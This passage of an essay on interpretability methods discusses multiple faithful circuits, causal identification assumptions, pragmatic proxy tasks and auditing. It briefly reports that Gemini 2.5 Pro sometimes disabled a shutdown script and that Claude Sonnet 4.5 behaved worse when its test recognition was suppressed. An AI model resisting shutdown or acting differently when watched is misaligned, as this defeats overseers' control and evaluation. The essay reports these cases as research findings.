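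Even a component that carries the right information may do something unexpected with it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with zebra finches. Temporarily silencing a brain region disrupts a bird's singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the bird recovers. The immediate effect comes partly from the disturbance to other regions, so it is a poor guide to what the silenced region does. Self-repair similarly complicates ablations in language models.

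Knowing what each part does also doesn't establish how the parts depend on each other. When a mouse prepares a movement, both halves of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. These results suggest that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

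Hu and colleagues put measurement before everything else, as "principle 0", since every later inference depends on it. Five principles follow:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a head or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information the model uses.
3. Distinguish having an effect from having a particular role.
4. Distinguish the roles of the parts from their organisation.
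5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, then reconsider the choice made in step 1.

Steps 2 to 4 mostly overlap with the table. Steps 1 and 5 add a check on the unit of explanation. For example, two SAEs trained from different random starts may have different features that span the same subspace, which would make the subspace the better unit. Hu and colleagues want researchers to return to these questions as results come in, rather than answer them only once. They support the framework with examples from past research but don't test whether it leads to better conclusions.

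### Two mechanisms in four units

The claim that a circuit is *the* mechanism is the hardest to support, because several circuits can pass the same tests. A network small enough to check by hand shows how. It computes XOR, which means that it should answer "yes" when exactly one of its inputs, A and B, is 1. It has four hidden units, each with an output of 0 or 1:

- Unit 1 is on when only A is 1.
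- Unit 2 is on when only B is 1.
- Unit 3 is on when at least one input is 1.
- Unit 4 is on when both inputs are 1.

The network adds units 1, 2 and 3, subtracts unit 4, and answers "yes" if the total is above 0.5.

| A, B | Units 1 + 2 | Units 3 − 4 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

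Units 1 and 2 give the right answer on all four inputs when the other two units are set to zero, and so do units 3 and 4. Neither pair works if it loses a unit, so both circuits are minimal as well as perfectly faithful. Yet they share no units and use different algorithms: "only A or only B" in one case and "at least one but not both" in the other.

Ablating single units in the complete network is more informative. Removing unit 1, 2 or 3 changes no answers, but removing unit 4 makes the network output "yes" when both inputs are 1, because unit 4 no longer cancels unit 3. Removing unit 4 would have no effect if units 1 and 2 were the whole mechanism, and removing unit 3 would break the network if units 3 and 4 were. Only an account that includes both pairs predicts the results of all four ablations.

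Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched trained networks for alternative explanations of the same behavior. In an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly, and an average of 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs outputs 0, 1 or 2. It can be read as OR if both 1 and 2 count as on, or as AND if only 2 does.

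They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm's steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. This test is stricter than comparing answers, but a group can pass even if neurons outside it also matter.

Many circuits still work when a harmless part is added, so the 85 circuits are not 85 rival theories. In the four-unit network, six of the 16 possible sets of units give all the right answers, but four of those six are just a smaller working set with extra units. The number of explanations also depends on the network's spare capacity. The median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, and it fell when they trained one network on several logic functions at once. Language models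 are far larger but also learn far more tasks, so we can't infer from these counts how many circuits to expect in one.

We should expect a task to have many faithful circuits, because the number of possible circuits grows much faster than the number of distinguishable outputs. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* uses this fact to prove that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. For example, 30 edges have more than a billion subsets. If every subset's total effect on one prompt lies between −10 and 10 logits, and we divide that range into intervals of 0.001 logits, each interval holds more than 50,000 subsets on average. Subsets in the same interval give the same answer unless the model's decision is extremely close. Matching the model's answer is therefore weak evidence for any one circuit, though this argument doesn't show that the model uses all the circuits that match.

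Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each 12-neuron group from the two-step questions. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the original logit difference was below 4, but in only 4 of the other 13.

This pattern could come from the neurons' effects adding up, without separate mechanisms. If each of 12 neurons shifts the score by 1 logit, overcoming a difference of 3.5 takes four neurons, and the 12 can be split into three separate sets of four. Overcoming a difference of 7.5 takes eight, and any two sets of eight must overlap. The measured effects were roughly additive, so the result shows that some groups contain no indispensable neuron, but it does not show that the model has two ways of finding the answer.

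### Criteria for choosing between circuits

Preferring the simplest explanation can't separate two pairs of the same size, and it did not single out one explanation in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues. Finding the smallest circuit is also computationally intractable in general, which is why *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does not require it. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) scores an explanation on both its faithfulness and its complexity, with a preference for short descriptions. This gives researchers a principled way to compare explanations of different sizes. But a trained model need not use the shortest algorithm, and the four-unit network uses two where one would do.

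Testing a circuit with more varied interventions is often the better remedy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such interventions when a behaviour has several sufficient causes, and recommends restricting the permitted explanations when too many explanations fit the same observations. One such test is to predict the effect of ablating each component in the complete network, including those outside the circuit. Another is to predict answers on prompts not used to find the circuit.

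The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "active" brain regions because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. The equivalent check in interpretability is to run the full analysis on a network with random weights. In one example, a simple classifier could partly distinguish positive from negative film reviews using the activations of an untrained language model. This control exposes methods that find an explanation in any network, but it can't be used to decide between two circuits that both work in a trained network.

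### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

Every study leaves some assumptions untested, so several researchers want papers to state them. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, distinguish validation from *identification*. A validation score, such as faithfulness, measures the outcome of an intervention. An identification assumption is needed to conclude that this outcome singles out the proposed mechanism. Lin and Liu list three such assumptions for activation patching: the circuit includes every route to the behaviour, the patch does not open a dormant route, and the metric captures the behaviour. A large patching effect can occur even if all three are false.

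Lin and Liu propose that researchers state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim, and on what basis. Researchers should then list their assumptions in a numbered section, test them or say what would count against each one, and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

In an audit of ten papers, including those by Wang and colleagues, Conmy and colleagues, and Makelov and colleagues, none had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the two, three did so with caveats, and two distinguished them.

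Lin and Liu chose the papers to cover four areas of research, and one person coded them all. They accept that such a sample can't show how common the problem is. Looking for a dedicated section is also a crude test, because a paper can examine an assumption without listing it. For example, Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the worry about parallel routes, even though Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads.

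In a second audit, two coders also found no such section in 30 papers. But they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, where a section of the main text would not appear, so this result adds almost nothing to the first audit. The coders often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (kappa was 0.26). Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted validation for identification, depending on how they resolved the disagreements. A stronger reason for disclosure than these figures is that readers can't easily challenge an unstated assumption.

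In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues match claims to evidence using three levels of causal question from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

| Level | Question | What a positive answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do a layer's activations predict refusal? | Refusal can be read from this layer |
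| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, would a certain change have made it refuse? | The change would have worked in this run |

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could take about half to mean more than the evidence supports. The researchers themselves assigned each verb, such as "encodes", to a level of claim, so the figure counts possible misreadings rather than false claims.

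The third level is less of an obstacle here than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, while a doctor can't treat the same patient in two ways at once. The difficult part is deciding what to hold fixed, such as whether backup heads may respond. An answer at the third level still does not show that an explanation is unique. To address this, Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to specify the *equivalence class*, the set of explanations that their evidence can't distinguish. Someone who had tested only isolated circuits in the four-unit network should report both pairs.

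### Judging interpretability by practical results

Some researchers doubt that searching for a complete mechanism is worth the effort. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved away from complete reverse-engineering. The team now measures progress with *proxy tasks*, which are objective tests, run on current models, that stand in for a larger safety goal.

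The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) is work by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Alignment tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. Nanda stresses that this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

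The team's experience with SAEs also supports using proxy tasks. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress mainly by reconstruction error and sparsity, without knowing how small an error would be good enough. It learned more from practical tests. It had expected classifiers built on SAE features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

Long lists of requirements could also discourage useful exploration. Lindsey's team tries out features, classifiers and steering until it has an idea of what is happening, and finds objective tasks useful mainly as a final check. Nanda's team gives its explorations about two weeks to show promise and recommends trying the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of problems. The model's written reasoning suggested it was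 confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so the researchers did not need to look for a circuit.

A practical test can make some preconditions unnecessary. If the goal is to make a model less aware of being tested, it doesn't matter whether other directions would also work, whether the chosen direction acts through a route the model normally uses, or how well an SAE reconstructs the layer. But the behaviour must still be present, the score must be able to register a change, the test cases must be new, and a control must rule out general damage. A rise in misaligned behaviour from 0% to 8% could mean that the model had behaved well only because it recognised the tests, or that the intervention impaired it. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size helps distinguish these explanations.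 If a method fails a practical test, researchers need to run a positive control and check the code before blaming the method.

Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on the proxy but fail on the real goal. Nanda's team accepts this danger and gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now", which could do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team recommends looking for such gaps by testing under different conditions, while Joshi and colleagues want researchers to work out in advance which assumptions must hold.

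If the claim is that an intervention improves behaviour under reproducible conditions, a direct test is more convincing than an argument that the circuit is unique. The same test is much weaker evidence that a model has no hidden goal, because such a goal might affect behaviour only in untested situations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that supporters of complete reverse-engineering give this reason for their approach. Evidence about those situations is needed, but a circuit that explains a few prompts doesn't provide it either.

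The two approaches also overlap more than the debate suggests. Nanda's team counts a falsifiable prediction about a model's internals as a proxy task. It also cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and other teams tried to find it. A circuit claim that correctly predicts new ablations would satisfy both sides.

### What an audit would catch

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes continuous review of published results. Researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results on a shared platform, and turn recurring lessons into guidelines that anyone could challenge. Software would trace each claim back to the evidence and assumptions behind it. The motivating example is two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how small networks learn a form of abstract multiplication. A third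 paper later found that both accounts were partly right but not comparable, because the experiments used different methods.

Lan and colleagues give a ten-step audit for activation patching. Auditors define the behaviour, collect the code and data, and check the prompts, the corruption and the metric. They then confirm that the patches match the claim, measure the clean and corrupted baselines, and reproduce some of the results. Finally, they vary the analytic choices and review the causal interpretation, including any redundant components.

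In a hypothetical example, auditors examine a medical study that claims to have found the components a model uses to flag possible heart attacks. The study measures only the probability of the answer "urgent". Suppose a patch raises that probability from 0.30 to 0.40 and the probability of "non-urgent" from 0.30 to 0.45. By the study's measure the patch succeeds, even though the logit difference between the two answers has fallen from 0 to −0.12. The patch made the model more likely to give one of the two labels without moving it towards the right one. The auditors find several such components and reject the study's main claim.

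This audit would catch many of the failures described in earlier sections, including a missing behaviour, an unsuitable metric and a result that depends on one set of prompts. It could miss a misplaced hook, because rerunning the original code would reproduce the hook's effects, and in the medical example the auditors check only that effects appear where the paper reported them. They would need to inspect the hook itself. The ten steps also omit the checks for a dormant route, such as patching the whole layer, and any comparison with random or matched components, although the paper's wider guidelines ask for null baselines and tests outside the circuit.

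Lan and colleagues acknowledge that passing an audit does not make a study correct, and that the platform has no users yet. They respond to the objection that standards would restrict a young field by saying that the guidelines should be minimal, justified by evidence and open to revision. Requiring all ten steps for every early idea would slow exploration for little benefit, but a hospital about to rely on a circuit has good reason to require them.

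Even a careful audit could approve an incomplete explanation. If a paper presented units 1 and 2 as the mechanism for XOR in the four-unit network, auditors could reproduce its perfect score with any random seed and any of the four inputs. They would discover the other pair only by intervening on units the paper left out.
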